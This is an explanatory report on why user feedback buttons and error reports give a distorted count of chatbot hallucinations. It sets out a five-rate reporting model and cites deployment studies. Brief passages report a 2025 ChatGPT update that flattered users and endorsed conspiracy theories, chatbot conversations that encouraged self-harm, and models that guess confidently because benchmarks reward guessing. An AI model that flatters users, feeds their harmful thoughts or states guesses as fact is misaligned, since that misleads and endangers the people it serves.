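# User feedback and error reports as evidence of hallucination in deployed chatbots

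## What a hallucination is and how users can report one

Researchers and companies use the word *hallucination* for a false or invented statement that a chatbot presents as fact. A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, all run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous quantities of it. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are right, so a false answer usually reads just like a true one.

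Users who spot a hallucination can report it to the company, most easily by pressing a thumbs-down button next to the answer. A flag is an explicit report made by button or form. Flags cost companies little to collect and come from real use, so they are an appealing way to estimate how often chatbots get things wrong, but their usefulness for this depends partly on what people flag.

### What counts as a hallucination

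OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For example, the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can also misdescribe itself, for instance when someone asks how Google trained it or how it cites sources.

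The Danube flows through ten countries. If a user asks how many and the chatbot answers "twelve", it has hallucinated. If it declines to answer, it makes no claim about the Danube, though the refusal can still contain a hallucination if the chatbot gives a false reason for it. The answer "several" is true but unhelpful, and "ten" followed by six paragraphs on the river trade is true but may irritate some users.

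"Eight" is harder to classify. It was correct in 1989, before Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up, so the chatbot may be reproducing an old atlas. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* counts trouble with out-of-date training data as hallucination, alongside convincing quotations with no basis in fact. That is defensible, because any fact-checker would mark "eight" as false today. But an outdated answer isn't invented, and fixing it takes fresher sources rather than a model that guesses less, so it is worth counting outdated answers separately where the data allow. A bare thumbs-down doesn't allow it, because a user who presses the button on "eight" leaves the same record as one who presses it on "twelve", on the refusal or on the lecture about river trade.

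### Why models guess

OpenAI traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text that isn't labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a birthday that appears rarely in the text can't be worked out from patterns. The model can still produce a date, because a date is the kind of text that usually follows. Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of models count only right answers. A model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over 365 such questions, guessing would produce on average one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and would still score higher than saying "I don't know" every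 time. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 363 points lower, and it would raise the score only when the chance of being right was better than even. OpenAI wants the main tests changed in roughly this direction, so that they penalize confident errors more than admitted uncertainty.

Accuracy scores can mislead readers about how often a model gives false answers. Of two small OpenAI models from 2025, the older scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. These rates come from one test, and people ask chatbots for much more than short facts. User reports could mislead in a similar way, because someone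 who wanted a date and got "I don't know" may well press thumbs-down too. A model that hallucinates much less may therefore not get many fewer complaints.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A slightly longer answer might read, "The Danube rises in Germany, flows through twelve countries, passes Budapest and empties into the Black Sea." It contains four factual claims, and one of them is false. The *claim-level error rate* is the share of factual claims that are false, here 25%. The *response-level error rate* is the share of whole answers that contain at least one false claim. For a sample containing only this answer, that rate is 100%.

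The gap between the two rates grows with the length of the answers. If an answer makes *n* claims, and each has the same independent probability *p* of being false, then the probability that the answer contains at least one falsehood is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 20, this comes to about 0.33, so if one claim in fifty is false, about one response in three contains a false claim. Real errors are not independent. A chatbot that has mixed up two people with the same name will get several claims wrong in a row, and this clustering lowers the response-level rate for a given claim-level rate.

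A thumbs-down applies to a whole answer, so it is natural to compare a count of flags with the response-level hallucination rate. Even this comparison assumes that users press the button to rate the answer in front of them. When Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, showed 13 eBay customers a prototype feedback tool, some thought the thumbs rated the content just generated, while others thought they rated the feature as a whole.

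### The thumbs-down and the reason menu

Frik and colleagues, academic researchers working with eBay, also inspected 40 products with generative AI features as of March 2025. Eight had no dedicated way to give feedback. The other 32 usually offered a two-way vote, most often thumbs up or down. Many followed the vote with a comment box and a *reason menu*, a list of things that might have been wrong.

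What the four big chatbots ask at this point varies, and their help pages describe the menus only in part:

- **ChatGPT.** A user presses thumbs-down, then "Select an issue". OpenAI, in its help article on reporting content, names one entry in the menu, "Safety or Legal concern". The article deals with content that may break the law or OpenAI's terms of use, and a wrong date would hardly belong under that heading.
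- **Claude.** According to Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, a third-party tutorial last updated in March 2026, thumbs-down opens a dialog with a dropdown, "What type of issue do you wish to report", and a text field, "What was unsatisfying about this response".
- **Gemini.** The buttons are "Good response" and "Bad response", and choosing a reason is optional. The reason quoted in Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* is "Offensive / Unsafe". Users with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can press the button but cannot add further feedback.
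- **Copilot.** In Microsoft 365 apps, thumbs-down opens a pane that asks what went wrong; Microsoft gives no set list of reasons on its support page. There is also a "Send Feedback" command in Copilot Chat, where, as Posey (2025), in *Posey's Tips & Tricks*, describes it, the choice is between a compliment, a suggestion and a problem. For the consumer version, Microsoft's *How can Copilot help you?* directs people who meet harmful or inappropriate content to a flag icon or, in the app, to "Report".

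Companies disagree about what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are for, and Anthropic's own documents differ. In its help article on hallucinations, Anthropic offers the thumbs-down button for a response that was "unhelpful". In its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Reporting Mechanism for Harmful Outputs*, it offers the same button for outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful". Google explicitly asks anyone who sees a hallucination to click thumbs-down. Amazon Web Services, in the design guidance of Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, treats the thumbs as a rating of whether a response was helpful, so a false answer that pleased its reader would get a thumbs-up.

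A menu of reasons for negative feedback can help identify reports of hallucination. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's menu in May 2023, which had checkboxes based on the aims that AI systems be helpful, honest and harmless. A complaint about honesty is fairly close to a report of a hallucination. Some more recent menus are harder to use. Frik and colleagues had 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assess the feedback tools of a dozen products, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The staff encountered options such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". If professionals struggle with that distinction, a count of answers marked "inaccurate" probably includes a fair number that were only irrelevant and misses false ones marked as something else. Some menus in the wider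 review also allowed only one choice, so users could not select both reasons for an answer that was false and badly written.

### What the company receives

A flag is far more useful if someone can check the answer, which depends on what the company stores with the flag. In Microsoft 365, Microsoft records a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as the user presses it, but collects the question and answer only if the user then presses "Submit". If a user gives a thumbs-down and closes the pane without submitting, the feedback record shows displeasure but not whether the answer was false. Users who submit can also agree to send the chat history, the files that Copilot drew on and technical logs. The files matter because a summary of a document can be plausible and still wrong, and the error can be found only by checking the document.

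By default, Google attaches the user's conversation to the feedback, and Anthropic stores the related conversation whenever someone rates an answer, according to the terms of service quoted in ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant*. Specially trained teams at Google review the material, which Google keeps for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may then apply filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources.

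Employers can also control feedback. A company's IT administrator can read and delete the feedback that staff give on Copilot, which has their names attached, and can switch feedback off. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a similar switch for owners of its business plans. An organisation that turns the buttons off is missing from the count of reports, however many false answers its staff receive. When a business builds its own agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft shows the agent's maker the thumbs ratings as aggregate figures, which are useful for tracking satisfaction but little use for finding out which answers were untrue.

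Users mostly don't know what happens to their feedback, who will see it or what data go with it. Frik and colleagues found no indication of these things in most of the products they examined.

### Reports that bypass the thumb

Some complaints go through a separate form. OpenAI has a web form for content that may break its terms or the law. Gemini has "Report a problem", with an optional screenshot, and a "Report legal issue" command under each response. In its office apps, Google presents the "Report" command as a channel for abuse such as spam, fraud or illegal content and directs general feedback to "Good suggestion" and "Bad suggestion", but in the same help article it also invites users to report "inaccurate or unsafe responses". Some of the customers whom Frik and colleagues interviewed saw the thumbs as a simple vote, so when they had a serious problem to report, they looked for a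 reporting option or customer support instead. A dangerous falsehood could therefore be less likely than a trivial one to receive a thumbs-down.

Others wanted to report the problem to the chatbot itself, in the chat. Many people type corrections such as "that's wrong, it's ten" without thinking of them as reports. Such a *conversational correction* often identifies the exact error, which a thumbs-down rating never does. But the company learns of it only if a person or program searches the transcripts for it.

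Finally, users can complain elsewhere, through an app-store review, a forum post, a letter to a regulator or a lawsuit. These complaints can be detailed and public, but they may never reach the people who build the model. Varnau (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's own question-and-answer site, told a user in January 2025 that Microsoft staff would not see the complaint about Copilot the user had posted there.

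### From reports to an error rate

Suppose a company collects these reports and finds 1,000 flags for inaccuracy among a million answers. The flag rate is one in a thousand, but the share of answers that were false could be higher or lower, because some flagged answers will have been true and the other 999,000 include any false answers that nobody reported. Posey is fairly confident that most users won't take the time to send feedback. In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft warns of reporting bias, in which people with moderate views stay silent, and advises teams that find it to bring in other sources of data.

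## The steps between a false answer and a logged report

Before a false answer can show up in a company's count of hallucination reports, the user has to realise that it is false, bother to report it and pick the right reason from the menu. Most false answers probably drop out somewhere along the way. Some true answers also get into the count, because users sometimes take a true answer for a false one. A model with five rates keeps track of all this:

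- *e* is the share of answers that are false (the response-level error rate).
- *n*, the noticing rate, is the share of false answers that the user who received them recognises as false.
- *a* is the share of true answers that the user wrongly takes for false.
- *p*, the reporting rate, is the share of answers a user believes to be wrong that the user then reports.
- *c* is the share of those reports that the user files under a reason such as "not factually correct".

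Users correctly disbelieve a share *e·n* of all answers and wrongly disbelieve a share (1 − *e*)·*a*. They report a fraction *p* of both, and file a fraction *c* of the reports under the factual reason. The number of logged reports per answer, *R*, is therefore

$$R = p\,c\,[\,e\,n + (1-e)\,a\,]$$

Multiplying the rates like this doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each rate applies only to the answers left after the previous step. It does assume that *p* and *c* are the same whether or not the user is right, which is doubtful. Someone who knows that the Danube flows through ten countries is probably more likely to complain about "twelve" than someone with a vague feeling that the number is off. The model also leaves out people who choose "not factually correct" for an answer that was merely irrelevant. Given how much trouble eBay's staff had telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate",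 some users must do this, and they would add to the false alarms, the reports that call a true answer false.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use nearly the same equation for reports of harm from a vaccine or a bank's lending decisions. Their equation has one rate for true reports (here *n·p·c*) and one for false reports (here *a·p·c*), and they point out that neither can be estimated directly from the reports.

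### An invented million answers

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, with *e* = 5%, *n* = 20%, *a* = 1%, *p* = 2% and *c* = 50%. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| The user believes the answer is false | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| The user reports it | 200 | 190 |
| The user files it as "not factual" | 100 | 95 |

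The chatbot gave 50,000 false answers. The company logged 195 reports of false answers, of which 100 were correct and 95 were false alarms.

Two standard measures describe how good the flags are. Precision is the share of answers flagged as false that really are false, and recall is the share of all false answers that users flag. In the model,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,n}{e\,n + (1-e)\,a}, \qquad \text{recall} = p\,c\,n$$

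Here precision is 100/195, or 51%, and recall is 100/50,000, or 0.2%. These users are twenty times as likely to disbelieve a false answer as a true one, but true answers outnumber false ones by nineteen to one, so the reports are split almost evenly between false and true answers.

Precision depends on the chatbot's error rate, but not on the reporting rate or the choice of reason. A company that made its thumbs-down button twice as prominent might collect twice as many flags, but about half would still be false alarms, assuming the new reporters were as good at spotting errors as the old ones. If the share of false answers fell from 5% to 1% and nothing else changed, users would send 20 correct flags and 99 false alarms. False answers would have fallen by 80% but reports by only 39%, and precision would have dropped to 17%. So when users' reports become less accurate, the cause may be a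 better chatbot rather than worse judgment by users.

### More errors, fewer reports

Now suppose the company releases a new version that writes more persuasively. It gives false answers 6% of the time instead of 5%, but users notice only 10% of them instead of 20%. The other rates stay the same.

Out of a million answers, 60,000 are now false, and users notice 6,000 of these. They also disbelieve 9,400 true answers. If the same 2% and then 50% of these 15,400 cases pass the next two steps, the company logs 154 reports, 60 of them about answers that really are false. Logged reports have fallen by 21% while false answers have risen by 20%.

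Checking which flags are correct would make the new version look even better, because the number of correct flags has fallen by 40%. The noticing rate could also fall by less than half, from 20% to 16%, and the report count would still hide the extra 10,000 errors. With *e* at 6%, reports fall below the old 195 whenever users notice less than about 16.8% of false answers.

### Unequal noticing

Users may also notice some kinds of error much more often than others, even if they notice 20% on average. Suppose that half of the 50,000 false answers are easy to spot, like a wrong opening time for a shop the user is standing outside, and users notice 38% of them. The other half are hard to spot, like an invented court case that the user never looks up, and users notice 2%. The average is still 20% and the company still gets 195 reports, but 95 of the 100 correct flags concern the easy half.

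If the hard errors then doubled from 25,000 to 50,000, the total number of false answers would rise by half, but reports would rise only from 195 to about 198.

A developer who used the flags to decide what to fix would mostly fix errors that are easy to notice. Removing 80% of those errors would cut correct flags by 76% but false answers by only 40%, and five in six of the remaining false answers would be the kind users rarely notice.

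Something similar happens with complaints about other faults. In April 2025 a change to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse conspiracy theories. Users complained loudly online, and OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think the complaints worked partly because the fault seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts. Serious faults that affect only a small group of users may not produce posts that people want to share. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries that its monitoring of voluntary reports of drug side effects may miss safety problems in social groups that report less than others.

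### Why the count doesn't reveal the error rate

The company in the example knows *R*, which is 195 per million. It wants *e*. But the equation has five unknowns, and very different chatbots fit it equally well. With *p* and *c* fixed at 2% and 50%, each of these invented cases produces exactly 195 reports per million answers:

| False answers (*e*) | Noticing rate (*n*) | True answers disbelieved (*a*) | Correct flags | False alarms |
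|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1.95% | 0 | 195 |
| 1% | 96% | 1% | 96 | 99 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 100 | 95 |
| 20% | 5.75% | 1% | 115 | 80 |

The share of questions that get a false answer ranges from zero for the first chatbot to one in five for the last. The range is wider if *p* and *c* can also vary.

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when different values of it predict exactly the same data. Underreported counts are a well-known example in other fields. Suppose that events happen at an average rate λ and that each is reported independently with probability *p*. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean λ*p*. Any two pairs of λ and *p* with the same product therefore predict the same distribution of reports. For example, an average of 100 events with one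 in ten reported and an average of 20 with one in two reported both produce an average of 10 reports. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) traces this result to a 1998 paper by Moreno and Girón.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) shows that models with different reporting probabilities can fit a whole series of disease counts over time practically equally well. False alarms add another unknown. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Spatial Model to Correct for Misreporting in Count Data*, a study of COVID-19 in US states, allowed for both missed and false cases. The researchers had too little data to work out how the rate of false cases varied, so they assumed it was roughly constant. They say a model like theirs would typically need an informative prior (a starting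 estimate based on outside knowledge).

For tuberculosis in Brazil, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, could use World Health Organization estimates that the country's system detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Correcting the national count then mostly means dividing it by the detection rate, but a log of user flags doesn't come with an estimate of that rate.

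Duplicate reports can sometimes separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied complaints about street trees in New York, where few complaints from a neighbourhood could mean healthy trees or residents who don't call. Several people often report the same fallen tree. The first call establishes that the tree is down, and the number of later calls indicates how readily people there report things. The researchers found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens. This method rarely works for chatbots because usually only one person sees a given answer.

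### What checked flags prove

If fact-checkers go through the 195 flags and confirm that 100 of the flagged answers were false, then at least 100 of the company's million answers were false, so *e* is at least 0.01%. This lower bound requires the fact-checkers to be right and repeated flags on one answer to be counted once, but it requires no assumption about how many errors users notice or report.

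The company only needs to check a random sample of the flags to estimate the bound, because it can multiply the total number of flags by the precision in the sample. *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition* splits a provisional count of disease cases into true and false ones in the same way. The company could also check reports filed under other reasons or with no reason given. In the example, it would find another 100 false answers there, doubling the bound.

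Even doubled, the lower bound is 0.02%, and the true rate in the example is 5%. An upper bound is harder to get. From the flags, the company can confirm only that 95 answers were true, so the other 999,900 or so could all be false.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced this problem early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, medical staff had tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy, mostly people with symptoms. Without any assumption about everyone else, the test results "reveal almost nothing" about how many people had caught the virus. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that the tests' error rates lay within certain limits. Under those assumptions, the infection rate in Illinois was between 0.1% and 51.7%.

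The matching assumption for chatbots is that unflagged answers are no more likely to be false than flagged ones. It holds in the model as long as users disbelieve false answers at least as readily as true ones. They seem to do so on most subjects, though perhaps not on popular misconceptions, where a user may reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one. Under this assumption, *e* can't exceed the precision of the flags, so it lies between 0.01% and 51%.

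Bolder assumptions narrow the range. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} \times \frac{a}{n}$$

The reporting rate and the choice of reason have dropped out, so the remaining unknown is how much more readily users disbelieve a false answer than a true one. If the company assumed that they disbelieve false answers 5 to 50 times as readily, *e* would have to lie between 2% and 17%. That range is far more useful than 0.01% to 51%, but it is only as reliable as the assumption, which nothing in the flags supports. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) reports the same trade-off for COVID-19, where stronger limits on how selectively people were tested made the bounds much tighter but less credible. A firmer figure requires other data, such as an audit of randomly sampled answers,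 whether or not anyone complained about them.

### Comparing versions, topics and months

A company might not need to know *e* if it only wants to find out whether a new version is worse than the old one, because any distortion that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison.

The number of correct flags per answer equals the error rate *e* multiplied by recall. If recall is the same on both sides of a comparison, the ratio of correct flags per answer equals the ratio of error rates, and the company doesn't need to know the recall. Raw flags work less well, even when users' behaviour stays the same. If *e* rises from 5% to 6%, correct flags per million answers rise proportionally, from 100 to 120, but all flags rise only from 195 to 214 because the number of false alarms barely changes. Checking the flags before comparing them is therefore worthwhile.

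Equal recall means that *p·c·n* is the same for both versions being compared, but a new version can change any of the three terms. A more persuasive version lowers *n*. A redesigned menu changes *c*. If the company offers the new version to paying customers first, *p* could rise or fall. Stoner and colleagues found that they couldn't tell from their model alone whether a factor affected the number of tuberculosis cases or the share of cases reported, so researchers had to decide that in advance. A change of chatbot version raises the same problem, because it could affect either the number of false answers or the share reported.

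*Topics* are harder to compare than versions, because people know much more about some subjects than others. But Dai, Gradu and colleagues prove a result that allows informative comparisons even when recall is somewhat unequal. To apply this to chatbots, suppose medical questions make up 10% of a chatbot's answers but 17.5% of its flags, which is 1.75 times their share of answers. If medicine attracts at most 1.25 times as many flags per false answer as the chatbot's answers do on average, then medical answers must be false at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If medicine could attract twice as many flags per false answer, the bound drops to 0.875 and the company can't conclude that medicine is worse than average.

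This approach can work quickly when differences are large. The researchers tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Their tests allowed for groups that send in false reports at up to twice the average reporting rate, and still identified men aged 18 to 29 within 34 to 69 reports, depending on the test. But a topic with few flags may have few errors or errors that nobody notices, so the company can't call it safe without assuming that its users don't under-report.

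Monthly changes in the number of answers are easy to correct for, but any changes in users' willingness to report false ones are not. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* mentions publicity and a drug's time on the market as factors that affect whether people report a side effect, and says the agency's reports cannot be used to estimate how often side effects occur. News coverage of chatbot errors could plausibly raise both the number of answers and the willingness to report for a few weeks.

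Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, are more optimistic about comparisons over time, provided that the biases are stable and the method of measurement stays fixed. Their case study shows how misleading a raw count can be when those conditions aren't met. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A public database of AI incidents, compiled from news reports, contained two such cases for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms. The researchers also made estimates from usage figures and OpenAI's own data, which gave 2.4 million bad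 conversations out of 4 million in 2024 and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025, so the share of bad conversations fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. They also show an increase in the number of bad conversations, but by a factor of about 1.7 rather than the database's 5,000 or more.

Normal variation in feedback can also make real problems hard to detect. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), when users began to complain in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, the company at first struggled to distinguish their reports from this variation. It later found three bugs. Anthropic had the same difficulty in March 2026 with complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code. In both cases the complaints were about general quality. False statements may be harder to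 detect from user complaints because users can miss them altogether.

In the invented example, a rise in *e* from 5% to 6% adds 19 reports a month. Chance alone would make two months differ by that much about a third of the time. For a chatbot with a hundred times as many users, the same rise would take monthly reports from 19,500 to 21,400. Chance couldn't explain that increase, but a rise in the reporting rate from 2% to 2.2% could.

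## How often users rate answers and what a thumbs-down means

The 2% reporting rate in the last example is invented. A real rate is hard to measure because a company's logs don't record which answers users disbelieved. Logs do show how often people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a few research teams have published figures. These figures need careful reading because some count answers, some conversations and some users.

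### How many answers get a rating

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from its first three and a half months, all from users who had agreed to share them. How common feedback appears depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. Users rated about 4.5% of the bot's 2.8 million messages and gave at least one rating in 19% of conversations, while 31% of users gave a rating at some point.

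Ratings were concentrated in a minority of conversations. An average conversation contained about 12 messages from the bot, and if users had rated messages at random, about 40% of conversations of that length would have contained a rating. The actual share was 19%. Some of the gap arises because conversations vary in length. But conversations with any rating had nearly three on average, so some users apparently rate several messages in a row while most never rate any.

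Users rated messages more often at first. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's launch report, covers 9,197 early messages from the largest version of the bot, and users rated 7% of them. The novelty may have worn off later, or the small advertising campaign that brought in the first users may have attracted people who were more inclined to try the rating buttons.

People at work seem to use the rating buttons far less. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google programmers who used an assistant at work over nine weeks in spring 2025, leaving out anyone who had made ten requests or fewer. The programmers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, which is roughly one rating for every two programmers. About 2% of their 6,300 conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, because rating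 an answer interrupts the work.

ChatGPT users rated at least about 0.07% of answers, or one in 1,500, between June 2024 and June 2025. A random sample of one conversation in 10,000 from that period contained about 60,000 answers that users had rated and then followed with another message, which scales up to about 600 million rated answers in the year. The 0.07% figure assumes that users sent 2.5 billion messages a day all year, a rate they had passed by July 2025. The true share was probably higher, because traffic was lower for most of the year and the sample leaves out ratings of a conversation's final answer. It was still almost certainly far below BlenderBot 3's 4.5%.

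Microsoft's Copilot data can't be used in the same way to calculate how often users rate answers, because the researchers chose how many rated conversations to include. *Working with AI* (2025) uses two sets of US conversations with the free Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. One is a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, and the other is 100,000 drawn from conversations with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers did most of their analysis on the first set because they thought the users and tasks in rated conversations might be very different from the rest.

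Users report giving feedback much more often than logs indicate. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Of those, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately looked for people who gave feedback, so the 76% can't be applied to users in general. Also, a user who rated one answer in a session of thirty messages could count that whole session as a time they gave feedback. Even allowing for both, these answers are hard to reconcile with logs in which 2% or 19% of conversations contain a rating. People may well remember rating more often than they did.

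### Thumbs up and thumbs down

BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. On ChatGPT, 86% of the ratings in the sample were thumbs-up. At the minimum rating rate of 0.07%, about one ChatGPT answer in 10,000 would get a thumbs-down.

ChatGPT in 2025 was a much better chatbot than BlenderBot 3, and this surely explains part of the difference. But the 86% is a share of ratings, and more than 99% of answers may not have been rated. If satisfied users are even slightly more likely than annoyed ones to rate an answer, the approval figure rises without any change in the answers. Annoyed users can also retype the question or give up instead of rating the answer.

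ChatGPT users rated its answers to requests for information and advice more favourably than the drafts, code and other work they asked it to produce. The information may have been better, or its errors may have been harder to spot than, for example, a program's failure to run.

### Who rates, and when

The people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey were mostly young and interested in AI, so the results are only suggestive. Daily users were more likely than occasional ones to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though the association was weak. People who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. If these patterns hold more widely, enthusiasts are more likely than other users to flag a false answer. Flag counts would then overstate the share of errors that occur in the topics enthusiasts ask about.

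Among the 78 respondents who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason, given by 35%, was not knowing they could give feedback. Effort seems to be a small obstacle to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a larger one to doing anything more. Of the respondents who had given feedback, 95% found it easy, but only 29% of all respondents had ever written a comment.

Users also get little in return. The survey's 152 comment writers mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to report how well ChatGPT had handled their task. Only 11% had heard back from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reasons for writing. Someone who wants the right answer has more reason to look it up elsewhere than to press thumbs-down. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) also suspect, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment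 Data in Dialogue*, that ordinary users may not want the burden of rating answers, or may rate them unreliably.

Timing is a particular problem for ratings of false answers, because users may discover the error only after rating the answer. In 2023, ChatGPT users couldn't change a rating once they had submitted it. If a student gave a thumbs-up to a reading list and discovered at the library the next day that two of the books didn't exist, the company's records would still show a positive rating.

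Users of BlenderBot 3 gave thumbs-downs less often in conversations where its answers were worse. Xu and colleagues separated out about 60,000 "adversarial" conversations, in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, often because the user was abusive or was trying to provoke the bot. They then paid online crowdworkers to judge a sample of the bot's messages. The crowdworkers judged 22.8% of its messages bad in the adversarial conversations and 14.5% in the others. Yet users gave a thumbs-down to only 1.6% of its messages in the adversarial conversations, compared with 2.4% in the others. Anyone relying on thumbs-downs alone would have wrongly concluded that the bot did better in the adversarial conversations.

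### What a thumbs-down means

When users of BlenderBot 3 pressed thumbs-down, a menu offered "Off Topic / Ignoring me", "Nonsensical / Incorrect", "Rude / Inappropriate", "Looks like Spam / Ads" and "Other". Users chose "Nonsensical / Incorrect" for 1.04% of all messages, slightly less than half of the thumbs-downs. Because that option covers both gibberish and false statements, these figures don't show how many of the messages were false.

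Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge samples of messages that users had rated, with three people per message and a majority vote:

| What the user did | Share of the bot's messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no rating | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 2.26% | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 0.85% | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical or incorrect | 1.04% | 53.2% |
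| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 0.10% | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, other | 0.21% | 70.5% |

The ratings carry some information, because crowdworkers liked the messages with a thumbs-up best and most of the thumbs-down groups far less. But the thumbs-down was a weak detector of bad messages. Combining the rows shows that about half of the thumbs-downs went to messages the crowdworkers thought were good, and that only about 6% of the bad messages got a thumbs-down. That share is low because there were so many unrated messages, and one in six of them was also bad.

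In the reporting model's terms, that is a precision of about 50% and a recall of about 6% for bad messages in general. The figures for false messages could be quite different, but Xu and colleagues' breakdown of the faults that crowdworkers found has no separate category for falsehoods. Crowdworkers could also make mistakes. If the bot told a user from Leeds something false about Leeds, the user might be the only person who knew it was wrong, and a crowdworker reading the exchange later could easily vote "good".

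The measured precision of dislikes also depends heavily on how many crowdworkers must agree with the user. In the launch report, *BlenderBot 3*, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes of messages from a smaller version of the bot. That report counted a message as disliked if one of three crowdworkers objected to it, while the later study required two. The bot versions and dates also differ, but a looser rule would be expected to raise agreement with dislikes. A company that publishes the precision of its flags should therefore explain how its checkers decided whether a flag was correct.

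Mischief seems to explain only a little of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues trained a program on users' ratings to predict whether a message was good or bad. On messages where all three crowdworkers agreed, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A program trained on crowdworkers' ratings reached 88.8%.

Users and crowdworkers also disagree about why a message is bad. For the smaller version, users filed about 40% of their dislikes under "Nonsensical / Incorrect" and 47% under "Off Topic / Ignoring me", while crowdworkers put 27% of the bad messages under "Nonsensical / Incorrect" and 73% under "Off Topic / Ignoring me". This difference would change a count of "incorrect" answers by about a third. eBay's staff encountered the same confusion between irrelevant and inaccurate answers.

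For current chatbots, the closest evidence on why users give a thumbs-down comes from the messages they type. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages. Factual errors made up 18.55% of the signs of dissatisfaction, more than general negative remarks (9.64%) or objections to style (6.99%), but most of the signs concerned something other than factual errors. The mix for thumbs-downs could differ, since people may type a correction when a fact is wrong but only press a button when an answer is too long.

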